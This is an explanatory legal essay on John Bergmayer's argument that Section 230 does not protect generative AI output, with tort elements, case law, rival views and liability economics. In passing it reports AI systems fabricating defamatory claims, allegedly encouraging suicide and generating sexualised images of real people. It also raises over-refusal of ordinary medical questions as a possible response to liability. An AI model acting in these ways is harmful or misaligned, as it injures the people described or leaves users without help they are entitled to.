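# John Bergmayer on tort and product liability for harms caused by AI systems

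## John Bergmayer and the law his argument relies on

John Bergmayer is an American lawyer and the legal director of Public Knowledge, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology policy. He argues that companies offering generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material on request, should be liable under ordinary tort law for the harm it causes. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, might block such suits in the United States because it stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Bergmayer argues that Section 230 does not protect generative AI and that Congress should not pass a new law that does.

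His biography at Public Knowledge lists his fields as telecommunications, media, the internet and intellectual property. An older profile, ITIF's *John Bergmayer*, from when he was a senior staff attorney at Public Knowledge, adds that he has a law degree from the University of Colorado and is a member of the District of Columbia and Colorado bars. He therefore comes to AI liability from communications law, which fits what he has written. He discusses the reach of Section 230 at length but says very little about how an injured person would prove that a chatbot is defective.

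Public Knowledge campaigns for free expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. It has also defended Section 230 for years. In its guide to the law, it calls simple repeal "a mistake", and in a 2026 commentary, *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress*, it opposes several bills that would cut the law back. Bergmayer shares that position. Many people who want AI companies to face lawsuits also want social networks to face them, and would welcome the repeal of Section 230. Bergmayer wants to keep the law for what users post but denies it to AI companies, so his argument depends on a difference between the two.

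### What he has written on AI and liability

The record is short and centres on Public Knowledge's early 2023 essay *Sorry Sydney*, named after the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The essay carries no exact date, but in it Bergmayer mentions the Supreme Court's February 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* and replies to an article by Matt Perault in the legal publication Lawfare. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) dates Perault's article to 22 February 2023. Public Knowledge posted the essay before the Court decided *Gonzalez* that May.

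The second item is a comment Bergmayer made to the press about incentives, not legal doctrine. In May 2024, Google was expanding AI Overviews, the AI-written answers it shows with search results, and lawyers were warning that Section 230 might not cover them, as Heise Online's *Section 230* reported from Washington Post coverage. In a passage excerpted by Slashdot, Bergmayer said AI answers could ruin publishers that depend on search traffic, and that liability rules that push search engines to keep sending readers to outside websites might be "a really good outcome".

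The third source is a statement that Chris Lewis, Public Knowledge's president, prepared for a Senate forum on AI, privacy and liability held on 8 November 2023 (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Lewis (2023) thanks Bergmayer and three other colleagues for their contributions and cites *Sorry Sydney* for the organisation's view of Section 230. The statement presents Public Knowledge's position, which is that the companies that build and deploy AI should bear most of the responsibility. Lewis does not specify which passages Bergmayer worked on.

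He seems to have published little on the subject since. Public Knowledge's 2026 commentary *Data Brokers, and Other Things Not Covered by 230* is very probably his, since its author mentions having argued before that Section 230 protects neither business models nor AI output, and reuses a joke from *Sorry Sydney* almost word for word. But the commentary is about companies that trade in personal data. It repeats in passing that Section 230 does not cover the output of generative AI and contains nothing new about torts. Bergmayer has also spoken about AI at the Copyright Office, but his subject there was copyright, as the title *Opening Remarks at the “Copyright and Artificial Intelligence” Listening Session* indicates.

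### How Section 230 works

Suppose a user of a social network falsely writes that a local builder steals from his customers. The builder can sue the user for defamation, but not the network. A defamation claim against the network would require a court to treat it as the publisher of the user's post, which Section 230 bars, as *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) explains.

One sentence of the statute sets three conditions for the protection. The defendant must be a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", which includes websites, apps and internet service providers. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. And the information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If an employee of the network had written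 the accusation against the builder, the third condition would fail and the builder could sue the network as well.

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York decision, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, which treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages because the service moderated them. Under that ruling, a company that removed some offensive posts took on legal risk for all the posts it left up. Section 230 removed that reason not to moderate. Its protection applies even after a complaint, so the builder can write to the network, prove the post false, and still have no claim against the network if it leaves the post online. The California Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* to a woman who reposted another person's email after its targets had warned her that it was defamatory.

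Ordinary users get the same protection under Section 230. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), which Public Knowledge describes, a teacher sued students who had retweeted a defamatory image of her hacked web page. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the students. Someone who adds a comment to a retweet remains liable for the comment, because they wrote it.

Bergmayer defended a broad version of this protection in *Gonzalez*, where the plaintiffs wanted to hold Google liable because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos to its users. Bergmayer, Petros and Feld (2023), in *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, took Google's side. They argued that to publish, in the old common-law sense, is to communicate material to another person, and that a recommendation does this when it puts a video in front of a viewer, even if an algorithm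 chose the viewer. Lennett (2023), in *Gonzalez v. Google*, published Bergmayer's answers to a questionnaire just before oral argument. There he defended the protection on practical grounds, saying that without Section 230, online speech would become either "very tame and lawyer-approved" or an unmoderated wasteland.

The Supreme Court did not decide the question because it found that the plaintiffs had no valid claim even if Section 230 did not exist. In his Public Knowledge statement on the ruling, Bergmayer stressed that the law is "only a liability shield". If he is right that the shield does not cover a chatbot, a person injured by one still has to prove a tort.

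### The claims a plaintiff would have to prove

Four claims matter most. American tort law is mainly state law, so the details vary from one state to the next.

In American law, defamation requires a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, communication of it to at least one other person, harm to the plaintiff's reputation, and fault. A chatbot's answer to a single user about somebody else can meet the communication requirement. If the plaintiff is a private person, fault usually means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care over the truth. A public official or public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes an example of reputational harm, a Google AI summary that falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac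 as a sex offender. MacIsaac sued in Ontario, and Canadian defamation law differs from American law.

Negligence has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. For example, a company might be negligent if it released a chatbot to teenagers without testing how it responds to a user in distress, and a foreseeable injury followed. The families of two boys who died by suicide have made similar claims against OpenAI and Character Technologies, according to Public Knowledge's late 2025 commentary *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*.

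Strict product liability depends on whether a product was defective, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless. The plaintiff must show that the defendant made or sold a product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused injury during intended or foreseeable use. For AI, the most likely allegation is a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan for the product rather than in one copy of it. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An example would be a companion chatbot that its maker designed to deepen a child's emotional attachment, with nothing to interrupt a conversation that turns dangerous. The plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a "product".

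Failure to warn applies when a defendant knew or should have known of a risk that users would not see themselves, did not adequately warn them, and thereby caused an injury that a warning would have prevented. Plaintiffs can plead it as negligence or strict product liability. A developer would face this claim if it knew its model sometimes gives made-up drug doses, didn't tell users, and a user was injured by taking one.

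*Sorry Sydney* also includes a list of torts, written by the Bing chatbot rather than by Bergmayer. The essay reproduces a screenshot in which a user asks Bing to summarise the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind such chatbots, "including traditional tort claims". The reply lists negligence, strict liability, nuisance (here, interference with other people's property or with public resources) and defamation. Bergmayer writes that he will let Bing summarise the dangers, and he never goes through the list himself. The list is not a sound guide to the law. It describes defamation as covering "false or damaging statements", although a true statement is not defamatory however much damage it does. It extends strict liability to products that are "defective or dangerous", although a product such as a kitchen knife can be dangerous without being defective. It also omits failure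 to warn.

Bergmayer's own argument is more general. He writes in *Sorry Sydney* that existing rules should apply to new technology by default, and that under those rules companies have "a general duty of care" and can be liable for the harms they create and the costs they impose on others. The duty of care is part of negligence law. Taken literally, the claim about liability goes further than tort law does, because a careful company with a sound product is often not liable for an injury that follows from its use. Bergmayer does not say which tests a court should apply to a chatbot. He seems to be arguing that courts should hear these claims, rather than predicting that plaintiffs will win them.

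### Publishing and selling

Bergmayer generally reads Section 230 as protecting the activity of publishing, rather than "publishers" as a class. On this reading, YouTube is protected when it hosts, arranges or recommends what users upload, but not when it does something else. His standard example is an online marketplace that sells a dangerous product. He writes that "'Selling' is not 'publishing,'" so Section 230 does not protect the marketplace from a claim about the sale, even if an outside merchant wrote the listing.

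Courts have accepted this in cases against Amazon. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, a woman bought a replacement laptop battery from an outside merchant through Amazon's site. According to the California Courts opinion, she alleged that the battery exploded several months later and burned her severely, and Amazon replied that it ran an "online marketplace" and had not sold the battery. The appeal court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon. The law firm WSGR's summary says the claim rested on Amazon's own part in getting the battery to the buyer, not on the words of the listing. Another court made the same distinction in *Erie Insurance v. Amazon*, but Amazon escaped liability there on other grounds. This supports Bergmayer's remark that Section 230 is only a shield, since a company without its protection may still not be liable.

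In their *Gonzalez* brief, Bergmayer and his colleagues extended the distinction beyond defective goods, arguing that Section 230 does not block state and local regulation of business, or claims over the collection and use of personal data. They relied in part on *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica*, in which a federal appeals court let the city enforce its rental rules against booking sites because the rules applied to unlicensed bookings, regardless of what the listings said.

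In the same brief, Bergmayer and his co-authors said that a plaintiff cannot get around Section 230 by renaming the claim. They cited *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, in which the court asked whether the duty at issue came from the defendant's role as a publisher, whatever the claim was called. They also cited *Herrick v. Grindr*, in which a court rejected design-defect claims against a dating app because the claims came down to the app's failure to deal with offensive material from other people. A design-defect claim avoids Section 230 when the design causes the harm by itself. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point to a 2022 decision that allowed a claim over Snapchat's "speed filter". Plaintiffs said the filter's design encouraged fast driving, a danger that did not depend on anyone else's post.

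Software, however, makes it harder to distinguish selling from publishing. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the *Erie* court was right because Amazon had delivered a physical object. In *Amazon Isn't Liable for Defective Marketplace Sale (No Thanks to Section 230)*, he wrote that if the goods had been an electronic file, he would have suspected that "sale" was only another word for publishing. A chatbot's answer is text delivered over the internet, so calling the company a seller will not decide whether Section 230 covers the answer, and a court has to ask who created the words.

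## Why he says Section 230 does not protect generative AI

Bergmayer argues that the company behind a chatbot creates its outputs, or at least helps to create them. Both legal reasons he gives in *Sorry Sydney* concern Section 230's third condition, that the information must come from "another information content provider".

### New information and shared authorship

Developers train a large language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, to predict what comes next. The model answers a question by producing a likely continuation. It does not normally look up a stored page and copy it, so an answer can draw on thousands of pages without matching any of them. Bergmayer argues in the Public Knowledge essay that this makes the answer "new information", so a company that offers a language model is not republishing what other people wrote. He calls the contrary view "disingenuous"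 and adds that nobody would need millions of dollars' worth of computer chips just to republish. Matt Perault, whose proposal for a new liability shield he was answering, agrees that current law does not cover language models.

The argument fits some products better than others. Many chatbots now search the web and summarise the pages they find, so the source of a statement may be a page the user can open. In that case, whether the answer is "new" depends on how far it departs from that page.

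Bergmayer also argues that the company has no protection even if it is only a co-creator of an answer, along with the people who wrote the training text and perhaps the user. On his reading, the statute's words "in whole or in part" cover a co-creator, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company was the only author, or even the main one.

Courts have read "in part" more narrowly than that. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a website made its users answer discriminatory questions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, denied the site protection because it had materially contributed to what made the resulting profiles unlawful (Villanueva 2026, *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*). The site kept its protection for an open "Additional Comments" box, where users could write whatever they liked. Under this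 test, a company loses protection only if it helped to create the part that is unlawful, so supplying some of the words is not enough. The test is the main legal difficulty for Bergmayer's fallback argument, and his essay does not discuss it.

A company might also try to avoid both arguments by claiming that the chatbot is the "other" provider, since nobody at Google, for example, writes or foresees each reply from its assistant, Gemini. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* raises this possibility and quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who says that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

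### The YouTube analogy

Section 230 also covers ordinary users, so Bergmayer tests his reading on an example of one. He imagines watching a lot of conspiracy and anti-vaccine videos on YouTube, then making his own video repeating a defamatory claim from them. He would be liable for his video, and having learned the claim on YouTube would be no defence. He thinks the same rule applies to a company whose model has learned from other people's posts.

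The analogy supports Bergmayer's more general point that a service cannot use "uprooted facts or data" and then escape liability by saying that they came from somewhere else. Section 230 protects the publishing of what another person actually posted. He argues that when a company takes a claim from that post and restates it in its own voice, the claim is the company's own.

This fits *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, since the woman who reposted the email would presumably not have been protected if she had written the accusation herself. But Bergmayer's analogy leaves out the user, because a chatbot replies to a request and nobody asked the man in his example to make a video. Bergmayer also accepts that third-party content can keep its protection without appearing in full or verbatim. Protection must therefore end somewhere between an excerpt and a retelling, and he does not say where.

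### Applying the argument to three cases

Bergmayer makes his argument about generative AI "in general" and doesn't work through examples. The results below follow from his reasoning, but he has not endorsed them.

Section 230 protects a search engine that quotes a libellous web page word for word, because the words belong to the page's author and choosing an excerpt is part of publishing. This is true even if an AI system picked the excerpt. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI is used in this "extractive" way, and that chatbots differ because they generate new text. If the search engine adds a sentence of its own, such as "court records confirm this", the company is responsible for that sentence.

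Suppose a dentist shares a name with a convicted fraudster, and an AI summary merges their biographies and reports that the dentist went to prison for fraud. The source pages may all be accurate, and the false statement appears only in the summary, so a court has no other author to attribute it to. Bergmayer's argument is strongest here, and it succeeds even under the stricter *Roommates* test, because the merger is what makes the statement defamatory. Villanueva describes a similar case, *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block claims over errors a company allegedly introduced when processing public records. A Munich court has also held Google liable, under German law, for an AI answer that mixed up different companies, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

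The argument is weaker when the user supplies the libel. Say a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour poisons cats and asks it to turn the accusation into a polished post. The chatbot improves the grammar and adds nothing of substance. On a literal reading of "in part", the company helped to develop the post. But the man supplied everything defamatory in it, and under *Roommates* the company looks more like the maker of a spell-checker. The result changes if the model invents a witness or a date, because those details came only from the model. Defamation law poses a separate obstacle if only the man sees the reply, because the chatbot has not communicated the accusation to a third person. That obstacle does not arise when the chatbot Grok replies in public on X.

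### Jess Miers's case for protection

The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposing view in early 2023, in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She was then at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose partners included Google and Meta.

Her main argument is that the user provides the information and the chatbot is a tool, much like the "Additional Comments" box in *Roommates*, because ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody types a prompt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, doesn't encourage unlawful requests and tries to block them. In a comment under the article, she called this the strongest argument for protection.

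Miers also compares chatbots with search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the snippets Google's software generates for each search result, because their content came from other people's pages. In *Obado v. Magedson*, another court extended the protection to search terms that the software suggested. She thinks ChatGPT likewise rearranges and summarises what third parties have written. She admitted to Hendrix (2023), in *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, that "remixing" was a "very reductive" account of the technology, but thought it accurate enough for legal purposes.

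She also argued in Techdirt that without Section 230, developers would have to anticipate every harmful request, and a plaintiff could coax a chatbot into producing a libel and then sue over it. Small developers would be the least able to pay for a defence. She feared that companies might give up on safeguards, as online services had reason to do before Section 230.

The argument about prompts works well for the man with the grudge against his neighbour but badly for a neutral question. A user who asks "Who is this dentist?" has not provided the information that the dentist is a fraudster. The snippet cases don't help there either, because the snippets came from pages that somebody had written, and a fabricated conviction does not. A limit that Miers herself set supports the same conclusion. She told Hendrix that a service may edit other people's content only if it does not "change the underlying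 meaning", and that YouTube might be liable if it generated a defamatory title for someone else's video. The merged biography exceeds that limit because it completely changes the meaning of its sources.

Miers has since moved closer to Bergmayer's view. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. In her view, this makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, so Section 230 does not protect them. She thinks generative AI will eventually need an immunity designed for it.

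She opposes a blanket exclusion. In February 2026, at a conference on Section 230 held by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, she said that AI systems also rank and sort material, curate databases and edit text without changing its meaning. SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026) quotes her calling these "classically protected activities". Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026) reports her concern that a blanket rule could reach well beyond chatbots, to the ordinary ranking and editing of users' posts.

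That is a good objection to a badly drafted law, but a weaker one to Bergmayer, who had defended ranking and recommendation as forms of publishing in *Gonzalez*. Under his argument, a company loses protection for the content it generates but keeps it for arranging other people's content. His headline claim that Section 230 does not protect generative AI is broader than his reasoning, and an AI product that only sorts other people's posts should keep its protection.

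### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Senator Wyden

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and free speech online, took a middle position in February 2026. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* places cases on a spectrum from harmful content that the user created, for which the company is protected, to content to which the company materially contributed in a harmful way, for which it is not. In EFF's view, an AI tool that gathers existing information as a search engine does falls on the protected side, even if the result is defamatory, but a tool that fabricates something harmful does not. Many answers combine the user's input with the model's contribution, and EFF wants courts to decide those cases individually before Congress tries to write a rule.

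EFF and Bergmayer would probably agree about all three examples above, apart from some doubt over the neighbour's cats, but they may disagree about a fourth. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a builder stole from his customers, and an AI summary accurately restates the report in new words. EFF would seem to protect the summary because the content "was already published elsewhere". That reason is not convincing by itself, since the man who repeats a YouTube libel in his own video is also repeating something already published. Bergmayer's rule about uprooted facts would seem to leave the summary unprotected, but he concedes that protected content need not be verbatim, so his answer is uncertain too. This possible disagreement matters because AI search products write summaries like this all the time.

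Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who wrote Section 230 with Chris Cox, agrees with Bergmayer about generated content. "Section 230 should not protect AI companies over claims about the content they generate," he told the Cato conference, according to SiliconANGLE. A month earlier, when users were prompting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, he told Gizmodo that chatbots "are not protected" for what they generate (*Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*). Cox said much the same in 2023.

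Their view counts against any claim that the law's authors meant to cover chatbots. It does not bind a court, which must interpret the words Congress passed in 1996 and usually gives little weight to legislators' comments decades later. Wyden himself seems to see some room for doubt, since KLCC's *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026) reports that he would like the law's coverage of generative tools clarified.

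### What US courts had decided by December 2026

No US court appears to have ruled directly on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answer. The closest decision is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal trial court in California. The plaintiffs lost money after fraudsters promoted cheap Chinese stocks in Facebook and Instagram advertisements and then sold their own shares. They alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used generative AI to write some of the false text. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the text without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

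That reasoning supports Bergmayer's point about shared authorship and goes against Miers's argument that the content comes from whoever wrote the prompt. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg dismissed a similar case because those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam advertisements, and Section 230 covers that kind of distribution. Together, the two rulings distinguish generating content from recommending it, much as Bergmayer does.

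*Bouck* is still a limited precedent. Judge Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and he left open whether Meta's contribution was material. The case concerned an advertising tool, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Seeborg dismissed the case in June because the claim that Meta had made false statements to investors turned it into a securities case, which federal law barred the plaintiffs from bringing under state law.

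Other decisions are less conclusive. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same California court held that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still describes the status of generative AI output as "an issue of first impression", meaning that courts have yet to decide it.

One reason for the lack of rulings is that AI companies have seldom raised the defence. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not relied on Section 230 in a suit that Fortune covered in 2025. When Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation suit over its AI's statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, it argued about damages, publication and fault (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The companies may think the defence is weak, but they may also have tactical reasons for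 leaving it out.

An appeals court could settle the question, at least for its own region, but that may take years. According to Cope (2026), *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. An AI company that is denied that protection in a Californian federal court will usually have to fight the rest of the case before it can appeal.

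## Who should pay for AI harms, and how that would change design

Congress could pass a new law to protect AI companies even if every court read Section 230 as Bergmayer does. He opposes such a law because it would leave injured people and society as a whole to pay for the harm while the companies kept the profits. In his essay for Public Knowledge, he wrote that companies were rushing language models to market despite well-known risks. He thought that without a wider set of rules for AI, tort law was "one of the only checks" on reckless behaviour and dangerous products.

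Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that a company is liable for the mistakes of writers it hires, and that a law excusing the same mistakes by an AI system would give the company a reason to replace its staff, even if the AI did the job worse. This supports Bergmayer's view that new technology should start under existing rules, because an exemption would favour the technology over the people it competes with.

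Bergmayer's premise that AI lacks broad regulation still largely holds. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls the regulation of advanced AI models before their release "anemic", although California and New York now require developers to disclose some of their safety protocols. He also argues that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from running safety tests, because the results can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury, or that the company knew of the danger and should pay punitive damages. Ramakrishnan wants independent oversight before anyone is hurt as well as liability afterwards. Bergmayer could agree, since he presents tort law as a check while broader rules are missing.

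### Negligence or strict liability

Bergmayer's wording leaves open whether he wants negligence or strict liability. The difference matters for harm that reasonable care does not prevent.

In an invented example, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines causes $10 million of injuries a year. A better checking system would cost $3 million a year and cut the injuries to $4 million. In this example, courts make no mistakes, lawyers cost nothing and the company cares only about money.

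| Rule | Does the company add the fix? | Company pays | Injured people bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No | $0 | $10 million |
| Negligence | Yes | $3 million | $4 million |
| Strict liability | Yes | $7 million | $0 |

If the company is immune from liability, the fix costs it $3 million and saves it nothing. Under negligence, a court would call it careless to leave out a $3 million fix that prevents $6 million of harm, so the company adds the fix and owes nothing for the injuries that remain. Under strict liability, the company pays for those injuries too, but it still adds the fix because its total cost is $7 million with the fix and $10 million without it.

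Strict liability and negligence lead to the same safer design, so Bergmayer's objection to a liability shield doesn't depend on which rule he prefers. But only strict liability fits his principle that companies should bear the costs they impose, because under negligence the injured people still bear $4 million of those costs.

The choice between negligence and strict liability can also decide whether the product exists. If the chatbot earns $5 million a year before these costs, the company makes $2 million under negligence but loses $2 million under strict liability, so it would withdraw the product. Because the chatbot costs $7 million, withdrawing it is a good result if the $5 million reflects its full value to the public, but a bad one if it also saves people $6 million in medical bills and the company cannot charge for that benefit.

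Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence concerns benefits of this second kind, which he thinks general-purpose AI is especially likely to produce. He thinks strict liability would make developers bear all the costs of a model without receiving all of its benefits. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about doses to harm themselves, he expects the developer would train the model to refuse too many ordinary questions about medicines.

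The usual argument for strict liability is that an injured person can rarely find out what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan would address this problem within negligence law. If a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone.

He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster could bankrupt the developer, but his figures only partly support this. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster costing $200 billion. A $10 million safety programme cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Moving from the first programme to the second would cost it another $40 million but lower its expected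 loss by only $25 million, so it stays with the first, even though the second would reduce expected harm to the public by $1 billion. Under negligence, it would choose the second programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it would then owe nothing. Neither rule would make it buy the third, because its expected loss with no safety programme is only $100 million, half of what the third costs. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone cannot deal with harms this large.

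In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered a bill to make chatbot providers strictly liable. EPIC (2026), a privacy nonprofit, supported the bill, while NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, opposed it, arguing that AI output, unlike a defective brake pad, can't be fully predicted and that the state's fraud and negligence laws were enough. If Bergmayer means only negligence, at least part of the industry says it accepts the rule he is asking for.

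### Perault's objection and the restaurant comparison

Matt Perault, whose article Bergmayer was answering, feared that lawsuits would keep useful products off the market. In *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) predicted that companies would "dramatically" narrow their use of language models if any prompt could lead to long and expensive litigation. They might withdraw from some states, admit only users they had vetted, or block lawful speech to be safe. Google and Microsoft could afford the legal costs better than startups, so the industry would become more concentrated.

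Perault opposed complete immunity because it would give companies too little reason to prevent illegal output. He suggested a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, while publicly funded committees studied its effects. Companies would remain liable in some cases, such as when they were actively involved in federal crimes. Perault has since become head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

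Bergmayer conceded that large companies can better bear the cost of litigation and that liability shields can promote competition. But he said the same is true of most torts. A national restaurant chain can probably defend a food-poisoning suit more easily than a small restaurant, and he did not think the law should respond by "making it easier for small businesses to poison people". Perault had acknowledged that many people would welcome more cautious deployment, and Bergmayer said he was one of them.

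Public Knowledge has since shown more concern about products disappearing. Its 2025 commentary on chatbots and children discussed a California bill that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless the company could ensure that the chatbots would not have harmful conversations with them. The governor vetoed the bill, and Public Knowledge agreed that such a rule could unjustly restrict children's free expression. The bill proposed a ban, not a liability rule, and the commentary is not Bergmayer's own statement. Still, a company that fears lawsuits might restrict children's access in much the same way.

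The restaurant comparison is a good argument against letting small companies take less care, since bad food makes a customer just as ill in a small restaurant as in a large one. It is relevant to proposals for AI rules that take account of a company's capacity, such as Cistulli (2026) in the University of Chicago's business law review. The comparison allows for giving startups less paperwork, but not for holding them to a lower standard of safety.

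However, the comparison only applies to a restaurant that poisoned somebody, while Perault's worry also covers one that didn't but has to pay a lawyer to prove it. Suppose a plaintiff demands $1 million and has a 5% chance of winning. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, but if the defence would cost $400,000, a startup might sensibly settle for $150,000. A large company can afford to fight, and may do so to discourage future plaintiffs. Bergmayer correctly replies that most torts have this problem, but that doesn't solve it.

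Defenders of Section 230 value the law largely because it gets rid of weak cases early. Mike Masnick made this argument in Techdirt in August 2026, when he criticised the Ninth Circuit for treating the law as a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued. But using Section 230 this way also ends good cases. Ramakrishnan suggests a narrower method, in which judges could dismiss weak negligence claims early by ruling that the company owed no duty in that kind of case, or that no reasonable jury could find carelessness or causation. This would help companies that caused no harm without protecting those that did, although a ruling on the evidence may come only after both sides have paid for an expensive exchange of documents.

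Legal costs can also protect a careless company, and a liability shield would not help the people it injures. Ramakrishnan points out that the expense of proving carelessness lowers the settlements injured people can expect and may stop them from suing at all.

### Search engines and the websites they summarise

Bergmayer said that liability might usefully push search engines to keep sending readers to outside websites. He added that AI systems themselves rely on those websites' publishers for credible information. His remarks appeared in the Washington Post's technology newsletter of 15 May 2024, *Google’s AI answers could come back to bite it*, in which Will Oremus asked whether liability for AI answers would be a good thing.

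Tort law would protect publishers only indirectly, because it penalises harmful answers rather than the loss of readers. If Google made its summaries reliable, it would face few claims, and people would have even less reason to visit the original pages. Liability is more likely to help publishers where a mistake is dangerous and hard to rule out. The Post article gives the example of asking whether a mushroom is safe to eat, a question for which Google might show only links.

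Schneier hopes liability would lead Google to improve its AI summaries rather than show fewer of them. He cites tests from early 2026 that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI Overviews, which he calculates as 16,000 faulty summaries every second. His calculation assumes that every Google search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower. He thinks users and the people described in the summaries would benefit if liability forced Google to make serious errors very rare. But Google could instead stop giving some types of answers if that is cheaper than correcting them.

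In the same newsletter, Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, worried that innovation would suffer unless Congress extended Section 230 to AI tools. He thought uncertainty about liability would "haunt developers and investors", and that frivolous claims could add up and destroy small firms and open-source developers. Both he and Bergmayer expect liability to make companies more cautious, but Bergmayer focuses on the websites that would keep their readers, while Thierer focuses on the products that nobody would build. Thierer's concern is most persuasive for open-source developers, because someone who gives a model away may create large benefits for other people but have no sales income to pay a claim.

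### Dividing responsibility between users and companies

*Sorry Sydney* says little about which company should pay, or when the user should pay. Public Knowledge's 2023 Senate statement, to which Bergmayer contributed, goes further, although Lewis said the organisation did not yet have a comprehensive proposal.

Lewis would first ask whether existing law already covers the harm. If a company's AI hiring tool discriminates, civil rights law may be enough. Lewis would hold users liable for what they do maliciously or negligently, including negligently publishing AI-generated content. Developers and deployers would be liable for "structural or endemic" harms, which come from the system itself. Lewis argues that they are in the best position to find and reduce dangers because they are sometimes the only ones with access to the model, its training data and its test results.

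Under this scheme, someone who asks a chatbot for a fake news story about a rival and then posts it is responsible for the post. If a chatbot regularly invents criminal convictions, the companies behind it are responsible because its users cannot fix it. Lewis does not say whether a user's misconduct clears the developer of liability. The Fulcrum describes a 2026 federal proposal under which it would. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, though he thinks courts may need to limit the developer's duty.

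Lewis also suggests that an expert regulator could create safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions. This partly fits Bergmayer's position, because he accepts narrow shields in some circumstances and a company would have to qualify for this one. In the medicines example, the regulator could make the $3 million fix a condition of protection. As under negligence, the company would add the fix and the injured people would bear the remaining $4 million, but the company would know in advance what it had to do.

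Lewis expects that whether the developer or the deployer is liable will depend on the facts, and asks Congress to give judges guidelines. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Nover in *Section 230 won’t be a savior for Generative AI* that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the developer, depending partly on how much the deployer has changed the model.

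The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would usually hold the developer liable first. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists four possible claims against a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. For a design claim, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, which is close to a negligence test.

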